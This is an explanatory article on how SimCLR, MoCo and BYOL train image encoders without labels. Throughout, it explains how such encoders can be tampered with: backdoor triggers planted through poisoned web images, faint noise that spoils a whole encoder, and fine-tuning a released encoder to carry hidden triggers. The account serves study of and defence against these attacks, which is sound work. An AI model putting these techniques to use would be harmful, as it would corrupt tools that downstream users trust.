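# SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL: how contrastive and self-prediction objectives train image encoders, and how such encoders can be tampered with

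## Learning an image encoder without labels, and how it can be tampered with

SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL are three methods for training a neural network to describe images, using no human-provided labels. They are forms of self-supervised learning, in which the training task comes from the images themselves. Researchers at Facebook (MoCo), Google (SimCLR) and DeepMind (BYOL) published them between November 2019 and June 2020. All three train the network to give matching descriptions of two altered versions of the same photograph. SimCLR and MoCo also train it to give different photographs dissimilar descriptions, which BYOL does not do.

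Such training produces an image encoder that other people reuse for their own tasks. An attacker could tamper with the training images, which often come from the open web, or with the finished encoder, which several parties may handle. Several research groups have tampered with such encoders, and some ran the same attack against all three methods.

### Feature vectors and views

An encoder takes in an image and returns a list of numbers, the feature vector. In the standard version of BYOL the list has 2,048 entries. Ideally it keeps what is relevant in the picture and drops the rest, as Uelwer, Robine and colleagues (2023) put it in *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*. A single entry need not mean anything to a person. What counts is which images end up with vectors that point in the same direction, and the usual measure of that is cosine similarity:

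cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

Here v · w is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The result is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (6, 8) score exactly 1, because length doesn't affect the result. BYOL's loss uses the squared distance between vectors scaled to length 1, which is equivalent because it equals 2 − 2 cos(v, w).

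Suppose a company trains an encoder on photographs from the web, and a dog shelter later uses it to sort its pictures by breed. The shelter needs the encoder to give two Rottweilers more similar vectors than a Rottweiler and a poodle. Normally, labels would determine which pictures count as similar. Without labels, contrastive methods start by assuming that every image is its own class, as *A Framework For Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning And Designing A New Approach* (Falcon and Cho, 2020) explains.

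A single version of each image is too few to learn from, so these methods create more. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, the paper that introduced SimCLR, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) make a "view" of an image by taking a random crop, resizing it, distorting its colours and blurring it. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and training adjusts the encoder's weights until positive pairs get similar vectors. If the image shows a dog on a sofa, one view might contain the dog's head in a greenish light, and the other its chest and a piece of the sofa. To match them, the encoder has to rely on something that survives the cropping and recolouring.

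The encoder tends to give pictures of two different Rottweilers similar representations, even though the training task doesn't directly require it. This is presumably because the features that survive augmentation in one picture, such as the shape of the muzzle and the markings on the chest, also appear in the other.

### Collapse

An encoder can satisfy the task without using the picture at all. If it returns (3, 4) for every image, every positive pair scores a perfect 1, but the vectors can't be used to tell images apart. This failure is called collapse, and the term also covers encoders whose outputs are almost identical. In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, the BYOL paper, Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) note that a constant representation "is always fully predictive of itself". A loss that measures only agreement between views would therefore reach its best value when the encoder returns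 the same useless vector for every image.

SimCLR and MoCo prevent collapse to a constant output by training the encoder to tell the positive apart from negatives, which are views of other images. An encoder that gives every image the same output cannot do this. BYOL instead uses a self-prediction objective, in which one network predicts the output that a slowly changing copy of itself gives for the second view. Grill and colleagues acknowledge that collapsed solutions remain possible under BYOL's loss, but training did not end up there in their experiments.

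All three methods attach one or two small extra networks to the encoder during training and discard them afterwards, so the shelter receives only the encoder.

### Linear evaluation and reuse

Researchers usually evaluate an encoder with a procedure called linear evaluation: they freeze its weights, run labelled images through it and train a linear classifier on the resulting vectors. For each class, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and it picks the class with the highest sum. Because the classifier is so simple, it can separate the classes only if the encoder has already made their vectors linearly separable, so its accuracy on new images serves as a proxy for the quality of the features.

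The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. Grill and colleagues (2020) reported 1.4% accuracy for an encoder with random weights. After BYOL training, accuracy was 74.3% with a common mid-sized network and 79.6% with a larger one. SimCLR's best result, also from 2020, was 76.5%. In 2025, *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues) reported 88.4% for a much larger encoder that Meta had also trained without labels. The best encoder trained on captioned pictures in the same comparison reached 89.3%.

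The shelter would do much the same thing. It has perhaps a few hundred labelled photographs, which is far too few to train a large network from scratch but enough to train a small classifier on top of an existing encoder. Such a classifier is called a downstream classifier, and one encoder can support any number of them. *DINOv3* covers linear classifiers for plant and animal species. It also covers searches for matching artworks and landmarks, which need no classifier because they rank pictures by cosine similarity. *How many labels do you need?* (2026) tests DINOv3's predecessor on recognising marine species.

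Some companies sell access to an encoder without releasing it, so the customer sends an image and gets back a feature vector, as *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes. Even customers who download the weights can rarely inspect the training data or procedure, as *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out. A fault in the encoder reaches every classifier built on it, and the people who build those classifiers will therefore struggle to find it.

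### A backdoor through poisoned images

A backdoor is hidden behaviour set off by a particular input pattern, called the trigger. The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to images with the trigger. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that outputs "stop" for every image with a certain small symbol on it. At the shelter, the attacker might want the model to label every photograph containing a small coloured square as a Rottweiler, and to label all other photographs correctly so that nobody notices the backdoor.

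The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the classifier assigns to the target class. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) uses this common definition. If 1,000 images of poodles and beagles contain the square and the classifier labels 900 of them as Rottweilers, the rate is 90%.

The attack success rate should be compared with the rate for an untampered encoder, because a clean classifier also mistakes some beagles for Rottweilers. A broken classifier that calls every dog a Rottweiler would score 100%, so *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) also reports accuracy on clean images. Linear evaluation on ordinary photographs can't detect a backdoor, because none of the test photographs carries the trigger.

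*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who releases doctored pictures on the web and waits for a data-collection script to pick some of them up. The attacker takes no part in the training and doesn't need to know anything about the network or its settings.

An attacker could plausibly get pictures into a training set this way. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) found that outsiders could gain control of a modest fraction of popular web-scraped datasets. Checking every picture by eye is impractical at this scale because it takes about as much work as labelling them. In the version of the DINOv3 paper published in 2026, Siméoni and colleagues write that Meta started from about 17 billion images in public Instagram posts. Those images had passed content moderation, and an automatic procedure then selected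 about 1.7 billion of them for variety and balance, but neither step was meant to catch triggers.

It is harder to say how many poisoned pictures an attacker would need. Saha and colleagues planted their backdoors by altering 0.5% of the training images. Their main dataset had only 100 classes, so this was half of all the pictures of the target class. Nobody could add a coloured square to half of the Rottweiler pictures on the internet. Chen, Gui and colleagues report that far smaller shares, down to 0.001%, have sufficed against encoders trained on pictures with captions, but there the attacker can alter the caption as well as the picture.

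### Why the attacker has to work through similarity

The caption makes such a difference because it serves the same purpose as a label in ordinary supervised training. To plant a backdoor in a supervised classifier, an attacker can put the square on pictures of poodles and label them "Rottweiler", so that the classifier learns to associate the square with Rottweilers. An encoder trained on images alone has no labels to falsify. The shelter adds labels only later, to its own clean photographs, which the attacker can't alter. For this reason, Li and colleagues note, supervised backdoor attacks often cannot be applied directly.

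The attacker can tamper only with the images. The training loss uses only which views come from the same image and, in SimCLR and MoCo, which come from different images. The attacker therefore has to make the encoder produce similar vectors for the trigger and the target class, usually by putting the square on real pictures of Rottweilers. The dog looks different from one view to the next, while the square hardly changes, so detecting the square is an easy way to make two views agree. Because the square appears only with Rottweilers, the encoder learns to represent it as another Rottweiler feature. A poodle with the square then gets a vector close to those of Rottweilers, and the shelter's classifier gives the wrong answer even though it was trained on clean pictures.

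Saha and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis, and two of their results support it. The attack failed when only one view of the pair contained the trigger, and it was ineffective against two older self-supervised methods that do not train the encoder to represent different views of an image similarly.

The account also implies a limit on the attack. The attacker chooses a target class, but the victim's classifier can output that class only if the downstream task includes it. If the shelter only separated dogs from cats, a poodle with the square would still be correctly classified as a dog, though a cat with the square might be misclassified as one.

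### Poisoning that spoils the whole encoder

Other attackers want the encoder to perform badly on every class rather than a particular one. He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, add noise to the training images that is too faint for a person to see. The encoder can then match two views of an image by their noise instead of by what the image shows. The loss still falls, so training appears to go well, but the encoder learns little about the images' content.

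This attack requires far more control over the data than a backdoor does. By default, He and colleagues alter every image in the training set, so the attacker would have to be someone like the host of the collection. The attacker cannot control the training, including the architecture and the starting weights. The motive may be respectable. He and colleagues mention a company that gathered billions of photographs of faces without consent, and noise of this kind could make such a collection useless for training.

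This attack has no trigger, so its effect is measured by the loss of accuracy in linear evaluation instead of an attack success rate. Using clean data downstream does not undo the loss. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained SimCLR on a poisoned version of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They then trained and tested the linear classifier on clean pictures from a different dataset, STL-10. Accuracy was 43.1%, compared with 78.2% for an unpoisoned encoder.

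The lack of labels also matters for this attack. Earlier noise of this kind was designed against supervised training and formed clusters that followed the class labels. It ruined supervised classifiers, but SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL still learned good features from the same images. Only noise fitted to the agreement between views seriously damaged these three methods.

### Changing the weights of a finished encoder

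An attacker can also alter the encoder itself instead of the training images. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) takes a clean, trained encoder and fine-tunes it with a new loss. One part of this loss moves the vectors of triggered images towards those of real images of the target class. Another part keeps the vectors of clean images where they were, so that classifiers built on the encoder keep their accuracy.

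The attacker needs the encoder's weights, some unlabelled images (not necessarily from the original training set) and at least one picture of the target class. They don't alter the shelter's photographs or interfere with the training of its classifier. Jia and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker, a provider that tampers with its own encoder and a third party that downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it. One altered encoder can carry several triggers, aimed at different classes in different downstream tasks.

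The attack does not work against a user who gets the encoder from a trustworthy source, as Jia and colleagues say and *DSBA* (2026) repeats for a newer version of the attack. This precaution does not protect against poisoned web images, because an honest provider can collect them unknowingly.

Recent work on backdoors mainly distinguishes attackers who can only place data from attackers who have access to the model. *FIDA* (2026) makes this distinction, as do Chen, Gui and colleagues, whose stronger attacker controls the entire training process, from the data to the architecture. The two kinds of attack can look identical to the shelter, because in both cases the encoder gives clean pictures normal vectors and gives triggered pictures vectors close to those of Rottweilers.

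The distinction between poisoning training images and modifying a finished encoder matters when comparing SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL. Poisoning relies on the victim's own loss to turn altered images into altered features, so changing the loss could plausibly weaken or strengthen the attack. If the attacker instead modifies a finished encoder, they supply the loss themselves, and the original training method can affect the attack only through the weights it produced.

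## SimCLR: contrast with the other images in the batch

Poisoned images harm an encoder through the victim's own training loss, so the damage depends on what that loss rewards. SimCLR is the easiest of the three methods to start with because it has only one encoder and doesn't store earlier outputs. Everything it compares comes from one batch, the group of images processed together before the weights are updated.

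### One training step

SimCLR makes two random views of each image in a batch of N, which gives 2N views. The encoder, usually a mid-sized network called ResNet-50, turns every view into a feature vector of 2,048 entries. A small network called the projection head then turns that vector into a shorter one of 128 entries, and the loss uses only the short vectors.

Each view in turn serves as the anchor, and the network has to pick out the other view of the same image, the positive, from the remaining 2N − 1 views. The other 2(N − 1) views are negatives. Chen and colleagues, who introduced SimCLR, use everything else in the batch as negatives without any selection, so a batch of 8,192 images supplies 16,382 negatives for every positive pair.

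For an anchor i with positive j, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

Here s(i, k) is the cosine similarity between the short vectors of views i and k, the sum runs over every view except i itself, and τ is the temperature. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and acts as the probability the network gives to the right answer. SimCLR averages the loss over all 2N anchors, then adjusts the encoder and head weights together. Chen and colleagues call this loss NT-Xent, short for "normalized temperature-scaled cross entropy". Earlier methods used the same loss, and many papers call it InfoNCE.

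For example, a batch of two images has four views, so each anchor has one positive and two negatives. Suppose the positive has similarity 0.9 and the negatives have 0.1 and −0.2. At temperature 0.5, the three exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 0.67, so the probability of the positive is 6.05/7.94, or 0.76, and the loss is about 0.27. At temperature 0.1, the exponentials are 8,103, 2.72 and 0.14, and the loss is about 0.0004, which leaves the encoder almost nothing to learn from the same similarities.

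A collapsed encoder also does badly under this formula because it gives every view the same vector. All similarities are then 1 and the three candidates tie, so the encoder does no better than guessing. The loss is log 3, or about 1.10, at any temperature. In a batch of 4,096 images, it would be log 8,191, or about 9.0.

### How much each negative counts

Write p(k) for the probability that the network gives to candidate k. The slope of the loss is then

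for a negative k: ∂ℓ/∂s(i, k) = p(k)/τ

for the positive j: ∂ℓ/∂s(i, j) = −(1 − p(j))/τ

Training moves against the slope, so it raises the similarity of the positive and lowers that of every negative. Wang and Liu (2020) point out in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* that the pushes on the negatives add up to exactly the pull on the positive. The temperature changes how the push is divided among the negatives. Each negative's share is proportional to exp(s(i, k)/τ). In the example, the negative at 0.1 receives 65% of the push at temperature 0.5 and 95% at temperature 0.1. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives that the encoder most easily confuses with the anchor.

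The loss seems to work well mostly because of this concentration on close negatives. Wang and Liu also trained encoders with a simpler loss that pushes all negatives away equally hard. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, these encoders reached 48.1% accuracy in linear evaluation, against 75.1% with the ordinary loss at temperature 0.3. When the simpler loss used only the 4,095 closest negatives, accuracy rose to 74.3%, so the exponentials aren't needed if the close negatives are selected some other way.

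The loss can concentrate too much on the closest negatives. As the temperature approaches zero, only the closest one counts, and Wang and Liu's encoder learned nothing useful in this limit. Of the temperatures Chen and colleagues tried, 0.1 gave the best ImageNet accuracy after a short training run, at 64.4%, compared with 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1. Yet the encoder trained at 0.05 was the best of these at the training task, finding the positive 90.5% of the time, so skill at matching views is evidently a poor measure of feature quality.

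### Alignment and uniformity

Because the logarithm of a fraction is a difference, the loss splits into two terms:

ℓ(i, j) = −s(i, j)/τ + log Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ)

The first term falls as the positive pair moves together, and the second falls as the anchor moves away from everything else. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, turned this observation into a theorem. Once scaled to length 1, all vectors lie on the surface of a sphere, though one with many more than three dimensions. Let f(x) be the scaled vector of view x, let M be the number of negatives, and subtract log M from the loss, since that part grows with M whatever the encoder does. As M goes to infinity, the rest approaches

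−(1/τ) E[ f(x) · f(y) ] + E[ log E[ exp(f(x) · f(x⁻)/τ) ] ]

where E is an average, x and y are a positive pair and x⁻ is a randomly drawn view. The first term reaches its minimum exactly when the two views of every image get the same vector, which is perfect alignment. The second reaches its minimum when the vectors spread evenly over the whole sphere, which is perfect uniformity, provided an encoder can achieve that. With a finite set of images no encoder can have both, because perfect alignment shrinks each image to one point and finitely many points can't cover a sphere evenly.

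Wang and Isola then measured the two properties separately. Their alignment measure is the average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² over positive pairs. Their uniformity measure is the logarithm of the average of exp(−2‖f(x) − f(y)‖²) over random pairs. Lower is better for both. A collapsed encoder scores 0 on each, which is the best possible alignment and the worst possible uniformity.

Among 306 encoders trained on STL-10, the most accurate did well on both alignment and uniformity. Because this correlation might have other causes, Wang and Isola also took an encoder trained at a badly chosen temperature and continued training it to optimise the two measures directly. Accuracy fell when they optimised only one measure and rose steadily when they optimised both. The encoder collapsed if alignment had far more weight than uniformity.

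Wang and Isola also trained encoders from scratch on the two measures instead of the contrastive loss. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, in a MoCo-style set-up, this gave 74.6% accuracy, compared with 72.8% for the contrastive loss. On sentences from film reviews it did worse, with 73.8% compared with 77.5%, so the two measures can't fully replace the loss. Still, the measures describe the loss's behaviour better than the older idea that it maximises the information shared by two views. Wang and Isola cite earlier work in which a tighter estimate of that information often led to worse features.

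Neither term depends on what the pictures show. Wang and Liu point out that if two images trade places on the sphere, each together with its other view, the loss stays exactly the same. The loss could therefore be just as low if a Rottweiler's nearest neighbours were teapots instead of other Rottweilers. The sensible grouping has to come from the features that survive the alterations and those that are easy for the network to compute. An attacker can't change the loss, but can exploit this by adding a feature to the pictures.

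### What Chen and colleagues found by changing one part at a time

The quality of the features depended heavily on the choice of alterations. Chen and colleagues tried cropping, colour distortion, rotation, blurring, noise and others, singly and in pairs. With only one kind of alteration, the network could match the views almost perfectly but learned poor features. Random cropping combined with random colour distortion worked best.

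"A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations" explains that changing the colours at random helps because it blocks a shortcut. Two crops of one photograph usually have a similar mix of colours, and a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell one photograph from another. An encoder trained on crops alone could match two crops of a dog on a sofa by their proportions of brown and beige, without detecting the dog. Random colour changes make the histogram unreliable.

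Supervised training does not need strong colour distortion. When Chen and colleagues raised the distortion from an eighth of its normal strength to full strength, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while that of a supervised network fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. This is probably because the labels already penalise a supervised network for relying on colour where colour doesn't predict the class.

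The network could also match two views of an image without relying on what the image showed. Training ran on many chips, with both views of an image on the same chip. Networks like ResNet-50 rescale their internal values by averages over the batch, and when each chip computes its own averages, these can reveal which views belong together. Chen and colleagues prevented this by computing the averages across all chips.

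Leaving out the projection head lowered classification accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The vector before the head was also more than 10 points better for classification than the vector after it, which is why users keep the encoder and discard the head. Chen and colleagues suspected that the loss removes information from the vector it is applied to. To test this, they added rotations to the alterations and trained a small network to tell which of four rotations an image had undergone. It was right 67.6% of the time from the encoder's vector, but only 25.6% of the time from the head's output, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Training pushes the head's output to stay the same when an image is rotated. The head seems to do this by discarding information about rotation, so the encoder can keep information that a later task might need.

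Larger batches improved SimCLR's accuracy, but the gain shrank with longer training or a better rule for setting the size of the weight updates. After 100 passes through ImageNet, accuracy was 57.5% with a batch of 256 and 64.8% with a batch of 8,192. Much of this gap came from the update rule, since one better suited to small batches raised accuracy to 62.8% with a batch of 256. After 800 passes the difference was under 3 points, and batches above 8,192 brought no further gain. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) added a layer to the projection head and got 71.0% with a batch of 512 and 71.3% with 2,048. According to Grill and colleagues, BYOL is less sensitive than SimCLR to both batch size and the choice of image alterations.

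After 1,000 passes through the data, the full SimCLR method reached 69.3% accuracy in linear evaluation with the standard ResNet-50. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 63.8% with the same network, and supervised training reached about 76%. The 76.5% usually quoted for SimCLR comes from a network four times as wide. These figures are from 2020, and DINOv3 has since far exceeded them.

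### False negatives

The shelter's photographs contain many Rottweilers. If two of them land in the same batch, SimCLR treats each as a negative for the other and pushes them apart, although a useful encoder should place them together. Such pairs are called false negatives. *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation* (Huynh, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes how training pulls a dog's head towards a patch of its own fur while pushing it away from very similar fur on another dog.

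False negatives are rare on ImageNet. With 1,000 classes and a batch of 4,096, about eight of an anchor's 8,190 negatives belong to its own class. But they tend to be close to the anchor, and the loss pushes close negatives away hardest. If a second Rottweiler has similarity 0.7 to the anchor and a teapot has 0.1, the Rottweiler gets about 3 times the teapot's push at temperature 0.5 and about 400 times at temperature 0.1. Wang and Liu measured the effect on the small images of CIFAR-10, where lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.07 reduced the average similarity within a class from 0.37 to 0.04. *Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning* (2020) also found that as the features improved during training, more of the closest negatives came from the anchor's own class.

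Huynh and colleagues tried to find the false negatives without labels by comparing each negative with several extra views of the anchor's image. About 40% of their guesses were right, but dropping two suspected false negatives out of 8,190 negatives still raised accuracy by as much as one point. In their main comparison, SimCLR scored 66.4%, dropping the suspected false negatives gave 67.4%, and treating them as additional positives gave 68.2%. Treating them as positives is riskier, and it lowered accuracy when the guesses came from a cruder method.

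*Incremental False Negative Detection for Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports that false negatives do more damage on datasets with more classes, even though they are rarer there. It compares SimCLR with a version that uses labels to leave out all false negatives, and the gap between the two was wider on those datasets. Perhaps the encoder learns fine distinctions less well when training pushes apart the few examples it has of each class, but the result doesn't establish the cause.

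Pictures that an attacker has marked with the same trigger are also negatives for one another. SimCLR therefore somewhat counteracts the clustering of triggered images that a backdoor needs. Experiments with poisoned data are needed to determine whether this effect is large enough to matter.

### When an easy feature crowds out the rest

Researchers added colour distortion because they had noticed the colour shortcut and knew how to remove it. Other features can be just as easy to match and survive all the standard alterations. The encoder may then learn those features and little else, a problem called feature suppression. Chen, Luo and Li studied this by building datasets in which they controlled the competing features.

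In one dataset they laid a handwritten digit over each ImageNet photograph, repeated in nine places so that random crops would usually contain a copy. They then varied the number of different digit images. The more they used, the better SimCLR's features became for recognising digits and the worse they became for recognising the objects in the photographs. The number made little difference to a supervised network trained on the same pictures with the ImageNet labels. When there are many distinct digits, SimCLR's encoder can identify the positive almost from the digit alone, but when there are few, many photographs in a batch share the same digit and the encoder still has to use the photograph.

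Another dataset had two digits on an empty canvas, one always 20 pixels wide and the other between 20 and 80. The table shows how well a linear classifier could identify the 20-pixel digit from the resulting features.

| Training | Large digit 20 px | 50 px | 60 px | 80 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
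| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

At 80 pixels and the higher temperature, SimCLR's features were barely more useful for recognizing the small digit than those of a network with random weights. Accuracy on the large digit stayed above 97% throughout. This gap came from the difference in size between the digits, without any tampering.

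The encoder kept representing the small digit for longer at the lower temperature, which fits the way a low temperature concentrates the loss on close negatives. Once the large digit separates most of the views, the negatives that remain close have a similar large digit, and the encoder needs the small one to tell them apart. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) found much the same with images that varied in colour, texture and shape. When the study made the matching task easier, by raising the temperature or giving less weight to close negatives, the encoder represented colour well but texture and shape badly. Making the task harder shifted the balance, but neither changing the temperature nor reweighting the negatives eliminated suppression.

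In their third test, Chen, Luo and Li attached a random number to each image as extra channels, next to red, green and blue, and left those channels untouched when they made the views. A few bits of this number were enough to ruin the features learned from the picture. Since b bits can distinguish 2ᵇ images, each extra bit roughly doubles the batch size at which the picture is needed to tell images apart, and that size soon exceeds the whole dataset. Other contrastive losses didn't help, nor did a memory of negatives like MoCo's.

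BYOL also suffered in preliminary runs on the same data. This evidence is thin, because Chen, Luo and Li give no figures and leave methods without negatives to later work. But the result makes sense, because all three methods train the encoder to make two views agree, and any feature that both views share will satisfy that objective.

The weakness also appears in ordinary data. *CytoNet* (2025) trained SimCLR on microscope images of the human cerebral cortex to learn features that distinguish brain areas, but the images the encoder placed closest together often came from different areas and had similar tissue shape and blood vessels. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names watermarks as a superficial pattern that can mislead objectives of this type, and proposes a different objective to avoid this problem. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*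 (2026) addresses the problem in leukaemia diagnosis, using SimCLR as its main comparison.

A backdoor trigger, such as the coloured square on the Rottweiler pictures, is another feature that both views can share. In the digit and random-number experiments, every image carried a mark and the marks varied, so the encoder could use the mark instead of the content. A trigger, however, is the same on every poisoned picture and absent from the rest.

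If 0.5% of the training images are poisoned, as in the experiments of Saha and colleagues, a batch of 4,096 contains about 20 of them. For a poisoned anchor, detecting the square rules out about 99.5% of the negatives, so training strongly favors learning to detect it. But some 40 views carry the same square, and the encoder has to use the dog and its surroundings to tell them apart. This suggests that the encoder would learn the square alongside the dog's features without displacing them, which is what the attacker wants, though none of the experiments on feature suppression tested this directly. The faint noise that He, Zha and Katabi add to every training image is more like the random numbers, and it does displace the features of the image content.

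### The same loss with captions

The contrastive loss is now most prominent in encoders trained on images and text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on about 400 million images and captions from the web. The positive for a picture is its own caption, and the negatives are the captions of the other pictures in the batch. Each caption also serves as an anchor, with the pictures as candidates. Both encoders map to the same vector space, so the shelter could compare a photograph with the vector for "a photo of a Rottweiler" without needing any labelled pictures. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) describes using CLIP this way on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for.

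SigLIP, introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), replaces the choice among many candidates with a separate yes-or-no decision for each pairing of a picture and a caption. Training scales up more easily because no pairing has to be weighed against all the others. The success of this loss is a little surprising given the SimCLR experiments, where a loss built on the same kind of yes-or-no decision reached 51.6%, compared with 63.9% for NT-Xent. Adding a rule that picked out moderately hard negatives raised it only to 57.9%. The two settings differ in almost everything else, including the amount of data, so the results don't contradict each other, but they do suggest that the 2020 ranking of losses was specific to SimCLR's conditions.

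*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) combines the sigmoid loss with several other training tasks. The encoder also helps write captions, fills in hidden parts of images and learns to match a teacher network's outputs, a task related to BYOL's. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) reports that the encoder was trained on 40 billion image-text examples, in batches of about 32,000.

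The loss still has its weaknesses when images are paired with captions. Two photographs of different Rottweilers may have nearly interchangeable captions, but the loss treats each caption as wrong for the other picture. *Multimodal Semantic-Aware Contrastive Learning For False Negative Mitigation in 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) finds this a particular problem with medical scans, where many patients' reports overlap in meaning. *RzenEmbed* (2025), a model for searching across text and images, leaves a negative out of the loss if it is too similar to the positive. Feature suppression also persists. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) links it to the observation that CLIP gives very similar vectors to some images with quite different content.

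By late 2026, contrastive training on image-text pairs is the mainstream way to train a general image encoder. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) calls it the dominant paradigm for reusable visual features and extends SigLIP 2's approach to video and sound. Most encoders trained on images alone use other methods. DINOv3, for example, learns by matching a teacher network's outputs across views, which is closer to BYOL than to SimCLR. The two approaches produce encoders of similar quality. *TIPSv2* (2026), which is trained with text, beat a DINOv3 model of comparable size in four of six evaluations.

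Many of these encoders now process images for language models, and linear-evaluation scores only moderately predict how well they do this. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, attached 70 encoders to three small language models. The rank correlation between an encoder's linear-evaluation score and the combined model's performance was between 0.48 and 0.59. Some recent models have no separate image encoder, including a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* estimates how much an image helps each model predict the accompanying text. With the same number of image tokens, the image improved prediction by 0.20 nats more in a Gemma 4 model with an encoder than in the one without, although the two models also differ in size.

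## MoCo: a queue of negatives and a momentum encoder

SimCLR takes its negatives from the current batch, so more negatives require a bigger batch. Memory soon limits the batch size, because updating the weights through every view requires storing the network's intermediate results for all of them. *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2020) estimated that a batch of 4,096 images would need 93 gigabytes of memory on each graphics processor (GPU) in a machine with eight 16-gigabyte GPUs.

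MoCo, short for Momentum Contrast, gets many negatives while using small batches by reusing the outputs of earlier batches. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced it about three months before SimCLR appeared. MoCo stores only the output vectors, in a queue that normally holds 65,536 of them. Each vector has 128 four-byte entries, so the whole queue takes up about 34 megabytes.

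### One training step

MoCo makes two views of each image in a batch, which usually contains 256 images. The encoder being trained turns the first view into a vector called the query. A second network, the momentum encoder, turns the other view into a vector called the key. The two networks have the same architecture and start with the same weights.

The query's own key is its positive, and the 65,536 keys in the queue are its negatives. The loss has the same form as SimCLR's, with the queue in place of the rest of the batch. An encoder that gives all the keys the same similarity to the query has a loss of log 65,537, or about 11.1. The keys of the other 255 images in the batch serve as negatives only from the next step, once they are in the queue.

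MoCo then adjusts the trained encoder's weights to lower the loss. It treats all the keys as fixed (a stop-gradient), because a correction to the network that made them would have to pass back through every key in the queue. This also means that only the query moves away from its negatives, whereas in SimCLR both sides move. The momentum encoder's weights θₖ instead follow the trained encoder's weights θ_q:

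θₖ ← m θₖ + (1 − m) θ_q

The momentum m is 0.999 by default, so every weight in the momentum encoder moves a thousandth of the way toward its counterpart in the trained encoder. If a weight is 0.5 in the momentum encoder and 0.7 in the trained one, the momentum encoder's weight becomes 0.5002. Finally, the 256 new keys join the queue and the oldest 256 drop out. After training, users keep the trained encoder and discard the momentum encoder and the queue.

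### Why the second encoder has to change slowly

A queue of 65,536 keys covers 256 batches, so the oldest keys date from 256 steps ago. If the network has changed a lot since then, the similarity between a query and an old key partly reflects the difference between two versions of the network, and is a less reliable measure of how alike the pictures are.

Under the update rule, the momentum encoder's initial weights make up a share mᵗ of its weights after t steps, and the rest comes from the trained encoder's weights over those steps. After 256 steps, the share is about 77% for m = 0.999 and about two parts in a trillion for m = 0.9.

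He, Fan and colleagues measured linear evaluation accuracy on ImageNet for several values of m. They used a shorter queue of 4,096 keys, in which the oldest keys are only 16 steps old at the usual batch size. The table gives the remaining share for both queue lengths.

| Momentum | Share left after 16 steps | Share left after 256 steps | Accuracy with 4,096 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | training failed |
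| 0.9 | 19% | practically 0% | 55.2% |
| 0.99 | 85% | 8% | 57.8% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 77% | 59.0% |
| 0.9999 | 99.8% | 97% | 58.9% |

At zero momentum, the second encoder is a copy of the first, and the training loss oscillated without settling. A momentum of 0.9 lowered accuracy by almost four points, even though no key was more than 16 steps old. The drop would presumably be larger with the full queue, but He, Fan and colleagues report no such run. The share is also only a rough guide to how consistent the keys are, because late in training, when the trained encoder hardly changes, old and new keys would be similar even at a low momentum.

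### Comparison with a memory bank and with in-batch negatives

An earlier way to get many negatives was the memory bank, which keeps one vector for every image in the dataset. Each training step draws its negatives from the bank at random, and an image's vector changes only when that image comes up again. Wu, Mosse and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* that thousands of steps may pass between updates. On ImageNet, with batches of 256, one pass through the dataset takes about 5,000 steps.

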